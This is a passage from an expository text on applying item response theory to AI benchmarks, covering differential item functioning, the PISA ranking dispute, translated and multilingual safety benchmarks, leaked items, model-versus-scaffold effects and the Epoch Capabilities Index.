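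3. Estimate each held-out system's ability from each part by maximum likelihood, with its standard error. A prior would pull the two estimates by different amounts. Report perfect and zero scores separately instead of giving them an arbitrary number.
4. For each system, calculate

z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the estimates from the two parts and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. If the model holds and the item parameters are accurate, these z values should average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1.

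Suppose a system's ability estimate is 1.3 from 100 hard items and 0.9 from 100 easy ones, and the difference of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.33. That difference could easily be chance (z = 1.2). But if 20 held-out systems show an average difference of 0.4, the standard error of that average from their answers is only 0.33/√20, or about 0.07. Errors in the estimated item difficulties add uncertainty that all 20 systems share. If the difficulties were estimated from 30 systems and each has a standard error of 0.40, this contributes about 0.06. The total standard error is √(0.07² + 0.06²), or about 0.09, so the average difference is more than four standard errors from zero.

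The systems may still rank in the same order on both halves. But a system tested only on the hard items would get an ability estimate 0.4 logits higher than an equally able system tested only on the easy items, which is about half of B's lead over A in the worked comparison. The cause could be guessing, a response curve of the wrong shape or poor calibration of the items. A sensible next step would be to add a guessing floor to the model and repeat the check.

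For the content split, the spread of the z values is often more informative than their average, because some systems may be better at algebra and others at geometry, with no difference on average. With 20 systems, the standard deviation of the z values would be between about 0.7 and 1.3 by chance alone. It would be about 1.4 if the systems' true differences between the two subjects had a standard deviation of 0.33, as large as the standard error. Detecting smaller differences would require more items or more systems.

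The random split is the baseline for both. If its z values have a standard deviation of 1.3 across many systems, the standard errors are too small, perhaps because items within a passage depend on each other. A standard deviation of 1.4 for the content split would then be little evidence of a second trait. Repeating the random split several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

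## Do items behave the same way for every system?

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is harder or easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. A lower success rate alone is not evidence of DIF, because the group may have lower ability. To tell the two apart, a tester has to assume that some other items work the same way in both groups.

### Detecting a shifted item

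Suppose two developers, P and Q, have each released about a hundred systems, and all of them answer the same items. Under the Rasch model, the test for DIF has five steps:

1. Calibrate the items separately on P's systems and on Q's, setting the average ability to 0 each time.
2. Choose anchors, which are items assumed to be equally hard for both groups.
3. Average the differences between the anchors' two difficulties. This average shows how far apart the zeros of the two scales are.
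4. Subtract it from the difference for every other item.
5. Divide the result by its standard error.

| Item | Difficulty for P | Difficulty for Q | Difference | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor) | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | |
| 2 (anchor) | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | |
| 3 (anchor) | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The anchors look 0.5 logits easier for Q's systems, which means those systems are on average 0.5 logits more able than P's. Item 4 shows the same shift as the anchors, but item 5 is a full logit harder for Q's systems after correcting for this difference in ability. A system from Q has a 27% chance of getting item 5 right when an equally able system from P has a 50% chance. With a hundred systems in each group, the standard error of a corrected difference is roughly 0.36, so the shift in item 5 is unlikely to be chance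 (z = 2.8). In a test of 200 items that behave the same way for both groups, about ten would still reach the usual 5% significance level by chance, so testers normally correct for the number of items.

### Why the anchors must be assumed sound

If the tester had used item 5 as the only anchor, Q's systems would be 0.5 logits *less* able than P's, and the other four items would each be about one logit easier for Q. Both accounts predict exactly the same answers, because the zero of each group's scale is arbitrary.

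We can therefore learn only relative shifts from the answers. Item 5 is 1.3 logits harder than item 1 for P and 2.3 logits harder for Q, so one item has shifted by one logit relative to the other. We have to assume which one shifted, and here the conclusion about which developer has the better systems depends on that assumption. Methods that avoid calibration have the same problem. For example, the Mantel–Haenszel method compares test takers with the same total score, but that total includes any items that have shifted.

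Testers usually assume that most items are sound, or that shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and look for the items that move least relative to the rest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested such a method on simulated answers to 315 prompts in ten languages. They shifted some of the prompts by 0.46 logits, had the method choose 40 anchors, and counted how many of the chosen anchors had shifted:

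| Prompts that shifted | Shifted anchors, shifts in both directions | Shifted anchors, all shifts in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% |

When half the prompts became harder and none became easier, the method did worse than picking anchors at random. A cause that affects many items in the same direction, such as leaked questions, is therefore the hardest to detect. Solving this problem requires something besides the existing answers, such as new items that no system could have seen or someone to read the translations.

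### The dispute over PISA

The best-known dispute about DIF concerns PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which strongly influences education policy. According to TES's *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?* (2013), only about a tenth of the pupils answered all 28 reading items in the 2006 test, and half answered none. PISA used the Rasch model to estimate how each country would have done if everyone had taken the same test.

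The statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen reanalysed these data. They found very strong evidence of DIF between countries, and Kreiner said that no item worked the same way in all 56. They then ranked the countries on different groups of reading items, leaving out eight items that PISA had dropped in some countries. Depending on the items used, Canada ranked between 2nd and 25th, Denmark between 5th and 37th, and Japan between 8th and 40th. Kreiner concluded that the rankings were useless.

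Andreas Schleicher of the OECD replied in TES's *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (2013) that countries emphasise different topics, so pupils who have done more algebra will naturally do better on algebra items. A test without such differences could contain only what every school teaches in the same way. He also objected that Kreiner and Christensen had used one of 13 test booklets, with as few as 250 pupils in some countries. (They did run some tests on the other six booklets with reading items.) PISA had always published a range of possible ranks for each country, and its rankings were based on the whole pool of items.

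A larger pool helps if the shifts are independent. Suppose a country's advantage varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The choice of items then moves its average advantage by about 0.19 logits on a set of seven items, 0.09 on 28 and 0.05 on 100. Kreiner and Christensen's item groups were small, so Schleicher would expect some of the movement in their rankings. But the 2006 reading test was also fairly short.

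The OECD's own evidence mostly comes from science, which had 103 items in 2006. Before the test, countries rated the new items by how much they wanted them included. Adams, Berezner and Jakubowski (2010), in *Analysis of PISA 2006 Preferred Items Ranking Using the Percent-Correct Method*, ranked all countries on each country's favourites plus 22 older items. Most ranks hardly changed, and countries did not generally gain from their own choices, although Macao rose from 18th to 11th and Lithuania from 34th to 28th. Ranks moved more without the older items, and France fell from 25th to 33rd on its own favourites. These results show that experts could not predict which items would favour their country, but not how much a country could gain from the most favourable set.

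The OECD later tested that too, by picking for each country the 77 science items, out of 115, on which it did best. According to the OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?*, the gain was small compared with the differences between countries. Countries next to each other in the ranking could still change places, though, and a set containing two thirds of the items can't differ much from the full set.

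By 2018 PISA also allowed an item to have its own parameters in a country where the common ones fitted badly. In 58 of the 79 participating countries and economies, more than 85% of the reading items kept the common parameters. Country-specific parameters make the model fit better, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke's objection applies, because different pairs of countries are then compared on different sets of items.

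In Viet Nam, only 50% to 60% of the items carried over from earlier rounds of PISA fitted the common scale. Pupils there did better on multiple-choice and similar items, as a group, than their answers to open questions would suggest. Reviewers thought coaching on PISA-like items was the most plausible explanation, and the OECD did not report Viet Nam's results on the common scale.

Kreiner was right that the items do not meet the Rasch requirement, so a country's position depends on the items used. Schleicher's defence supports a more limited comparison, of average performance on a pool of items whose content countries have agreed on. This comparison can distinguish countries whose scores are far apart, but it gives little support for exact ranks in the middle of the table.

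### Translated benchmarks

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* looked for DIF between languages. About a hundred open-weight models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered the 250 MGSM items in 11 languages and 400 items from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. The same models answered every version, so a shift between languages means translation made an item harder or easier relative to the other items.

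The anchors were the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. Among the remaining items, the differences from English were large:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a significant shift, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Lowest and highest language | 34% and 63% | 21% and 69% |
| Average size of shift (logits) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

A shift of 1.14 logits lowers a 50% chance of success to 24%. With a hundred models, estimation error alone would produce an average shift of about 0.25 logits for items of medium difficulty, so most of the 1.14-logit shift is real. Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

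The percentages exclude the anchors, which were chosen because they were stable in the same data. If none of the MGSM anchors had shifted, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 36%. If they had all become harder in Swahili together, the method would have treated this as a difference between the languages.

Even so, models' rankings stayed mostly the same across languages. The researchers used the Rasch model to choose the most informative half of the items in one language, then compared models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on the full benchmark in another language. For models left out of the calibration, the median rank correlation was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU.

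The MGSM result is less impressive given that random halves reached about 0.96. On Global MMLU, random halves reached only about 0.70, so choosing items by difficulty helped. But choosing them by average accuracy worked just as well as using the Rasch model, reaching 0.954 on MGSM and 0.879 on Global MMLU. The two-parameter model did worse on Global MMLU, where choosing items by its difficulty estimates alone gave 0.795. Adding its discriminations lowered this only slightly, to 0.777, even though an item's discrimination in one language poorly predicted its discrimination in another.

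Rankings can remain stable even when this many items shift. For example, a bad translation that makes an item harder for every model need not change the models' order on that item. The shifts matter more when one system takes the test in English and another takes it in Swahili. If shifts averaging 1.14 logits are independent and normally distributed, they would change the average difficulty of 125 items by about 0.13 logits, and of 16 items by about 0.36.

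The overall difference between the languages is more uncertain. If systems score lower in Swahili, the test may have become harder or the systems may be worse at Swahili, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. A single correction for all systems would be enough only if their scores all fell by the same amount.

### Safety prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues found that systems do not all lose the same amount. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful, translated into nine languages besides English. They tested 16 models with up to four sampling settings each, making 61 configurations, and ran every prompt ten times. A safe response counted as a correct answer. Their model was

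P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + δ − b − γ − τ)))

where θ is the configuration's general safety and b is the prompt's difficulty in English. The other terms describe what changes in another language: δ is how much safer or less safe this configuration becomes, γ is how much harder the language is in general, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt. All three are zero in English.

Many GPT configurations were least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the usual expectation that models are less safe in languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's, were least safe in English. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this, since only about 2% of Grok's responses showed incomprehension.

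Using English rather than Swahili for the same prompts therefore favours GPT over Grok. This is a more serious problem for comparing systems than a prompt that is harder for all of them. If one developer reported English results and another reported Swahili results, correcting for the average difference between the languages would still leave an error that depends on the systems.

The shifts in single prompts (τ) were also real, because leaving them out made predictions of hidden answers worse. Without them, the chance that the model gave a safe response a higher predicted probability than an unsafe one fell from 0.94 to 0.89. Mistranslation caused some of the largest shifts, including one where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with extreme shifts and perfect translations,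 and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

The circularity appears here too. Standard methods that required an anchor to be stable in all ten languages found none, so Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 anchors that seemed to shift least. They then refitted the model with each other language in turn as the reference instead of English. Lists of the 100 largest shifts from two different references shared only about 55 entries on average, so whether a prompt counts as unusually hard depends partly on the reference. The finding about English was steadier, with English the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference they used.

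### Leaked items and practice on the task

Items can also behave differently across AI systems because of the systems' training data. The simplest case is a leaked item, whose answer was in a system's training data. Suppose System A from the worked comparison, with an ability of 1.00, takes System B's hundred items. It should get about 40 right. If 20 of the hundred items have leaked and A has memorised all 20 answers, it gets about 52 right, and its estimated ability rises to 1.49.

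If we know which 20 items were public before A's training ended, the leak is easy to detect. Without the leak, A would have had a 40% chance on each of them, so the odds against getting all 20 right would be about 90 million to one. But if all hundred items had leaked and become easier by the same amount, no comparison among them would show it. The tester would need new items as anchors, with difficulties calibrated on systems that had seen neither set. Another way to look for unequal preparation is to compare benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't, as Epoch AI has done.

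A system can also score higher by training on questions similar to the test items, without seeing the items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt discuss this in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024). It resembles the coaching suspected in Viet Nam, which seems to have helped with one kind of item, so the imbalance was visible. If a benchmark contains only multiple-choice questions, practice with that format may help on all of them, and the result looks like higher ability.

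The gain is real if the test is meant to measure performance on such questions, but misleading if the score is meant to represent a broader ability that the practice did not improve. Leaked answers are worse because the gain may not carry over even to new questions of the same kind.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all models the same additional training on the test task before comparing them. This makes the conditions more equal, much as giving all pupils the same practice papers would. But testers can do this only with models they can train, and the comparison then measures what each model can do after the additional training, which may differ from what its users get.

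### Model, scaffold or both?

So far we have treated the system as one test taker, but people often use its result to judge the model inside it. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated how much of an AI coding agent's ability comes from the model and how much from its scaffold. The main data were 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Bulut used a Rasch model in which

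ability of a run = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect is whatever the first two effects do not explain. It includes the gain when a scaffold suits one model unusually well, but also differences between software versions and between repeated runs.

On all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%. These shares are hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a scaffold has run only one model, its results can't show which of the two deserves the credit. Bulut therefore also analysed the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models:

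| | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 95% interval | 54–93% | 2–39% | 2–14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 95% interval | 82–93% | 4–14% | 2–6% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Its intervals are narrower because many of its models ran in several scaffolds. The model matters most on both benchmarks.

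However, these shares depend on which models are in the sample. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and models improved greatly over that period. The variances behind the 81%, 14% and 5% were 5.11, 0.85 and 0.31. If we compared only models of similar ability, so that the model variance was 0.5 and the other two variances stayed the same, the model's share would fall to 30% and the scaffold's would rise to 51%. This may partly explain why Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of the underlying models were often unreliable.

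Even when two models run in the same scaffold, the pair effects can distort the comparison. Their standard deviation was 0.56 logits in the 35 runs, so the gap between two models in one scaffold differs from the gap between their model effects by about 0.8 logits (root mean square). That is as large as System B's lead over System A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's agent. GPT-4o got one of its worst there, 26%, but reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. However, the order of two models changed in only 2 of the 15 comparisons where both had run in the same two scaffolds, and the gaps were small.

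Bulut's statistical model assumes that a scaffold changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. A scaffold with a better search tool might instead help mainly on large codebases. That would be DIF between scaffolds, and the variance shares do not test for it. Bulut also warns that public tasks may have leaked into training data. An AI model that had memorised some solutions would look more able in every scaffold, so the leak would increase the share of variance attributed to AI models.

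### Can invariance between models be assumed?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that invariance cannot be taken for granted even between language models. They define it by the condition

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait (θ in item response theory) and g is the group. Once we know a test taker's trait, the group should tell us nothing more about the distribution of its answers.

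Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but it would be absurd to say this had raised its general intelligence. Developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, so we have no reason to expect the same items to be equally hard for models of equal general ability.

The findings about safety support this. English prompts favour some developers' models and Swahili prompts favour others', a pattern that a single ability per model and a single set of item difficulties can't represent. The effect on MMLU seems to be smaller. Law makes up about an eighth of its questions, so a gain of 20 percentage points in law would raise the total by 2.5 points, which matters mainly when comparing models with similar scores. Paquin and Jain also found that, across a thousand models, ability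 in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with ability in the other subjects.

Some apparent DIF also disappears when testers separate the traits. In the HarmBench audit, most of the differences between developers on single items disappeared once Stewart and colleagues scored the three kinds of request separately. Scoring law and chemistry separately would also solve much of the problem in the MMLU example, without discarding any items.

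Sühr and colleagues are therefore right that invariance needs evidence, but a failed test of strict invariance does not make every comparison useless. A comparison's usefulness depends on how much the items' behaviour shifts between systems and whether the shifts favour one of the systems being compared. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and object mainly to treating the scores as measurements of a trait such as intelligence.

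Testing for invariance is harder with AI systems than with pupils. A single system gives one right or wrong answer to each item, or a few if the tester repeats it, so the tester can't tell from its answers alone how hard each item is for it at different levels of ability. The tester has to group systems, for example by developer or release date, and the groups are small. With 55 systems in each of two groups, the difference in an item's difficulty between the groups has a standard error of about 0.42 logits, so it has to be about 0.8 logits to be significant, even before correcting for the number of items.

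Testing sets of items is more practical than testing single items. If the tester decides in advance to compare 50 law questions with the rest of a benchmark, errors in the individual difficulty estimates largely cancel in the average. The average shift would then have a standard error of about 0.06 logits, provided the errors are independent, so a shift of 0.2 logits would be clearly detectable. The true standard error would be larger if some of the models share a base model, because such models tend to fail on the same questions.

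## Can different benchmarks be put on one scale?

The best AI models often score near the maximum on a benchmark within a few years, so comparing models from different years usually means combining different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. When it launched the index, Epoch AI said that models could be compared even if nobody had run them on the same benchmark, which is a claim of invariance for whole benchmarks instead of single items.

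### A whole benchmark as one item

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who model a benchmark score as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter model with C in place of θ, D in place of b and α in place of a. The difference is that the "item" is a whole benchmark and the result is a percentage.

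The slope mostly reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark's items all follow the Rasch model, half with difficulty −2 and half with difficulty 2. A system of ability 0 averages 50% and a system of ability 1 averages 61%. If every item had difficulty 0, the second system would average 73%. A mixed benchmark therefore has a flatter curve, which separates systems over a wider range of ability but less sharply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult on the index's scale. A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

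Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because item-level answers are often unavailable. This let them include many more benchmarks, but it rules out most of the checks described so far, since you can't tell from an average whether some questions leaked or whether a benchmark mixes two traits. The curve is also an approximation. In the example with two kinds of item, a slope of 0.45 gives the right average at ability 1, but at ability 4 the slope would have to be 0.68.

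Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible combinations. They kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks. Epoch had run a few of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but most came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. When a model had results from several settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. This slightly favours models that people have tested in many settings, because each extra result is another chance at a high score.

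### How shared models link two benchmarks

Models that have been tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1, and model P scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 2 and −1, so the hard benchmark must be 3 units harder. Model X has been tested only on the easy benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y has been tested only on the hard one and scores 38%, which puts it 0.5 units below that benchmark's difficulty. This is 2.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so Y is 1.5 units above X.

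This lead depends entirely on P. If P is one unit weaker in the hard benchmark's subject than in the easy one's, the true gap in difficulty is 2 and Y leads by only 0.5. If P is two units weaker, X is ahead. When many models take both benchmarks, such differences between subjects tend to cancel out, unless the models have the same strengths and weaknesses.

Data that Epoch AI published for an early version of the index show how thin these links can be. They cover three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American competition) and FrontierMath, which is much harder than either. The chain between them looks like this:

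GSM8K —— 5 models —— OTIS Mock AIME —— over 40 models —— FrontierMath

No model in these data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so a comparison across them has to pass through the middle benchmark. These are the five models that form the first link:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
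| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

The last column is the difference between the two log-odds, which would equal the gap in difficulty if both slopes were 1. It varies by more than two logits across the five models, partly because they all score near the bottom of the harder benchmark, where going from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds by 0.7. The models also have similar scores on GSM8K, so they provide little information about the slopes.

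The average of the five implied gaps has a standard error of about 0.5. With 40 models and the same scatter, the second link would have a standard error of about 0.2. The combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54, so removing all error from the second link would only lower it to about 0.5. The full index also connects these benchmarks through others, which makes the link more precise than this chain alone, but the least precise part of the connection still limits comparisons between distant models.

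Ho and colleagues saw signs of this problem. They think the index somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well on them. When they included models tested on fewer benchmarks, more models received implausibly high or low capability estimates.

### Does the scale depend on which benchmarks go in?

Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. Capability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the runs between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. (One unit is now about 24 points on the index, judging by the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.) The trend evidently does not depend on a few benchmarks. But the trend averages over many AI models, and a single model has only about seven scores, so its position could move much more if some were dropped.

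They also changed the benchmark that sets the zero and unit of the scale, which made little difference. This is reassuring about the computation but doesn't test the links between benchmarks, because the zero and unit are arbitrary.

Ho and colleagues also ran a more demanding check for signs that developers optimise their models for particular benchmarks or report only flattering results. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks (about 3 points on today's index). Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences that large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, so the result was not statistically significant.

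This is weak evidence that developers do not optimise for benchmarks. With so few benchmarks on each side, the check could easily miss a real effect of 3 points, which would be enough to reorder the leading models. It also can't detect an equal gain by every model on the reported benchmarks, because the fit would give those benchmarks lower difficulty estimates and leave the models' capability estimates unchanged. The same problem occurs when all anchors drift together.

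Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges both risks. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch runs some evaluations itself and takes others from independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. It has no similar remedy when developers optimise a model for a benchmark, and it accepts that the index overestimates some of these models.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch now fits the same formula with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The model also estimates how much scores scatter around each benchmark's curve. If the standard deviation of this scatter is 10 percentage points where the expected score is 50%, it is about 4 points where the expected score is 95%.

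The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalisation. GPT-4's 92% and 1% in the table above would not count towards the four, but the index keeps all the scores of any model that qualifies. The rule is sensible because scores near the ends of the range give little information about a model's position.

Two reference models set the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. They have no intervals of their own, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In a September 2026 table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, has a 90% interval only 2.3 points wide. The interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023 with a score of 96, is 18 points wide. The four highest scores in that table were:

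| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

These intervals overlap almost completely, but we can't judge from the overlap alone how well two of the models can be compared. An error in the estimate of how far the hardest benchmarks are above GPT-5 shifts all four models together, so their order stays the same. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) mentions direct comparison of models as an advantage of the new method. If two models have standard errors of 2 points each, roughly as in the table, and one leads by 2 points, the chance that the leader is really ahead is 76% when their errors are uncorrelated and 94% when the errors correlate at 0.8.

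The Bayesian version uses a distribution that cannot produce exactly 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026), Tim H objects that this choice affects the results. For a model expected to score 90% on a benchmark with the scatter described above, a result of 99.9% is about 20 times less likely than one of 99%. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% therefore makes the same answers count as much stronger evidence that the model is more capable.

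Scores also change between editions, because Epoch refits everything when new data arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By November, according to Epoch AI (November 2026), in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", GPT-6 Astra had 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. New results and the new statistical model could both have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's extra three points. Anyone who subtracts Fable 5.1's 164 from Fable 5.2's 174 may therefore be comparing two editions as well as two models. GPT-6.2 Astra later joined Fable 5.2 at the top, though neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

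### Same models, different benchmarks

Epoch also publishes single-domain versions of the index, which come close to a direct test of invariance. They keep the difficulties and slopes of the general index but estimate each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). If one capability accounted for all the scores, a model would get the same value in every domain, apart from estimation error.

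GPT-6 Astra's ability estimate is 170 from mathematics benchmarks and 164 from software engineering benchmarks. Fable 5.1's estimate from software engineering is 167, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra's, although Fable 5.1 is behind on the general index. A developer who tested GPT-6 Astra only on mathematics and Fable 5.1 only on software engineering would instead put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead.

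A single gap of this size might be chance, because a domain has fewer benchmarks than the general index and its estimates are noisier. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on software than their general index would suggest. Claude models have tended to score lower in mathematics, though the gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The founding paper found a similar pattern in vision. Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better.

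These specialities affect the links as well as the scores. If a new coding benchmark has results mainly from Claude models, their strength in coding makes the benchmark look easier than it is for other models. Another developer's model with an ordinary result on it would then get too low a score.

### How much should each benchmark count?

Ho and colleagues admit that their method lacks another kind of invariance. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count twice, even though the answers are the same. Suppose a model's results imply a capability of 1 on a coding benchmark and 0 on a mathematics benchmark. Weighting the two equally gives 0.5. Splitting the coding benchmark gives two estimates of 1 and one of 0, which average 0.67.

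Item-level data would avoid this, because each answer enters the likelihood once, whatever its benchmark is called. Ho and colleagues would like to move to such data for that reason. But MMLU, with thousands of questions, would then have far more influence on the estimates than a benchmark with fifty difficult tasks, and the model would treat those thousands of answers as independent evidence even if MMLU measures a slightly different mixture of skills.

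The Bayesian version gives less weight to a benchmark whose scores scatter widely around its curve. This makes sense when the scatter is noise, but less sense when the benchmark measures something valuable that other benchmarks miss, since that would also make its scores scatter. Down-weighting is a milder form of the Rasch practice of removing items that misfit. It also doesn't solve the problem of splitting, because the two halves of a split benchmark would still count as separate evidence.

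In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, covering only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. Like Epoch, they fit a curve for each benchmark to put the scores on a common scale. They then use a language model to measure how similar the benchmarks' descriptions are, and give less weight to a benchmark with many close neighbours. If two benchmarks have identical descriptions and no other close neighbours, each gets half the usual weight.

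Lin and Lin tested this with eight benchmarks, adding four exact copies of one at a time and counting how many places each model moved in the ranking. When each copy had scores for the same models as the original, models moved by 0.63 places on average, compared with 1.95 when all benchmarks had equal weight.

When only a quarter of those models had scores on the copies, the correction did slightly worse than equal weights, moving models by an average of 0.76 places rather than 0.68. The original and its four copies each get a fifth of the usual weight, so the subject gets its full weight only for models that have scores on all five, and a fifth of it for models that have scores on only the original. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it has scores on, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

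Correcting the weights did not improve predictions, however. Lin and Lin hid families of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest and compared this ranking with the hidden results. For models with at least three scores in a core set of ten benchmarks, the correlation was 0.839 with the correction and 0.840 without it. Using all the benchmarks instead of the core set helped more, raising the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The correction keeps duplicated benchmarks from distorting a ranking, but there is little evidence that it brings the ranking closer to any underlying ability. It also relies on descriptions of the benchmarks, and two benchmarks with similar descriptions may still test different things.

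### Anthropic's version and METR's time horizons

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which it introduced in the system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this version uses Epoch's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the results only as a plot, so the values in that post are read from the plot.

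The two indices use the same method, but each is fitted to its own mixture of benchmarks, so a value of 155 on one need not mean the same as 155 on the other, even if both use the same two reference models. Models with scores on both indices could link them, just as shared test takers link two examinations. But if nearly all of those models were Claude models, the link would reflect Claude's particular strengths and might be wrong for a model from another company.

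The research organisation METR links tasks differently, by measuring how long each one takes a human and fitting a curve of an AI model's success against that time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that the model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Human time replaces the estimated difficulty, so METR can add new tasks without needing AI models that have taken both the old and new ones.

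Human completion time can serve as a common scale only if tasks that take humans equally long are equally hard for AI models. Otherwise, changing the task suite changes the estimates. For example, suppose a model's horizon is one hour on the original suite, and each doubling of human time lowers its log-odds of success by 0.6. If METR replaced those tasks with ones that take people just as long but are 0.6 logits harder for AI, the same model's horizon would fall to 30 minutes. Running the same models on both suites would reveal the shift. Without this check, mixing estimates from the two suites would confuse the shift with a difference between models. The choice of statistical model also matters. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, written by a statistician who worked on this for METR, says that this choice increasingly affects the time-horizon results.

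### What kind of link the index provides

The index does not equate benchmarks in the strict sense of Dorans and Holland. Epoch deliberately collects diverse benchmarks, so they measure different constructs. They also differ in reliability, and the links between them depend on which developers' models are used to estimate those links. The index uses the kind of formula that testers use for calibration, which puts tests of the same content on one scale, but its benchmarks cover different content, such as software engineering and competition mathematics.

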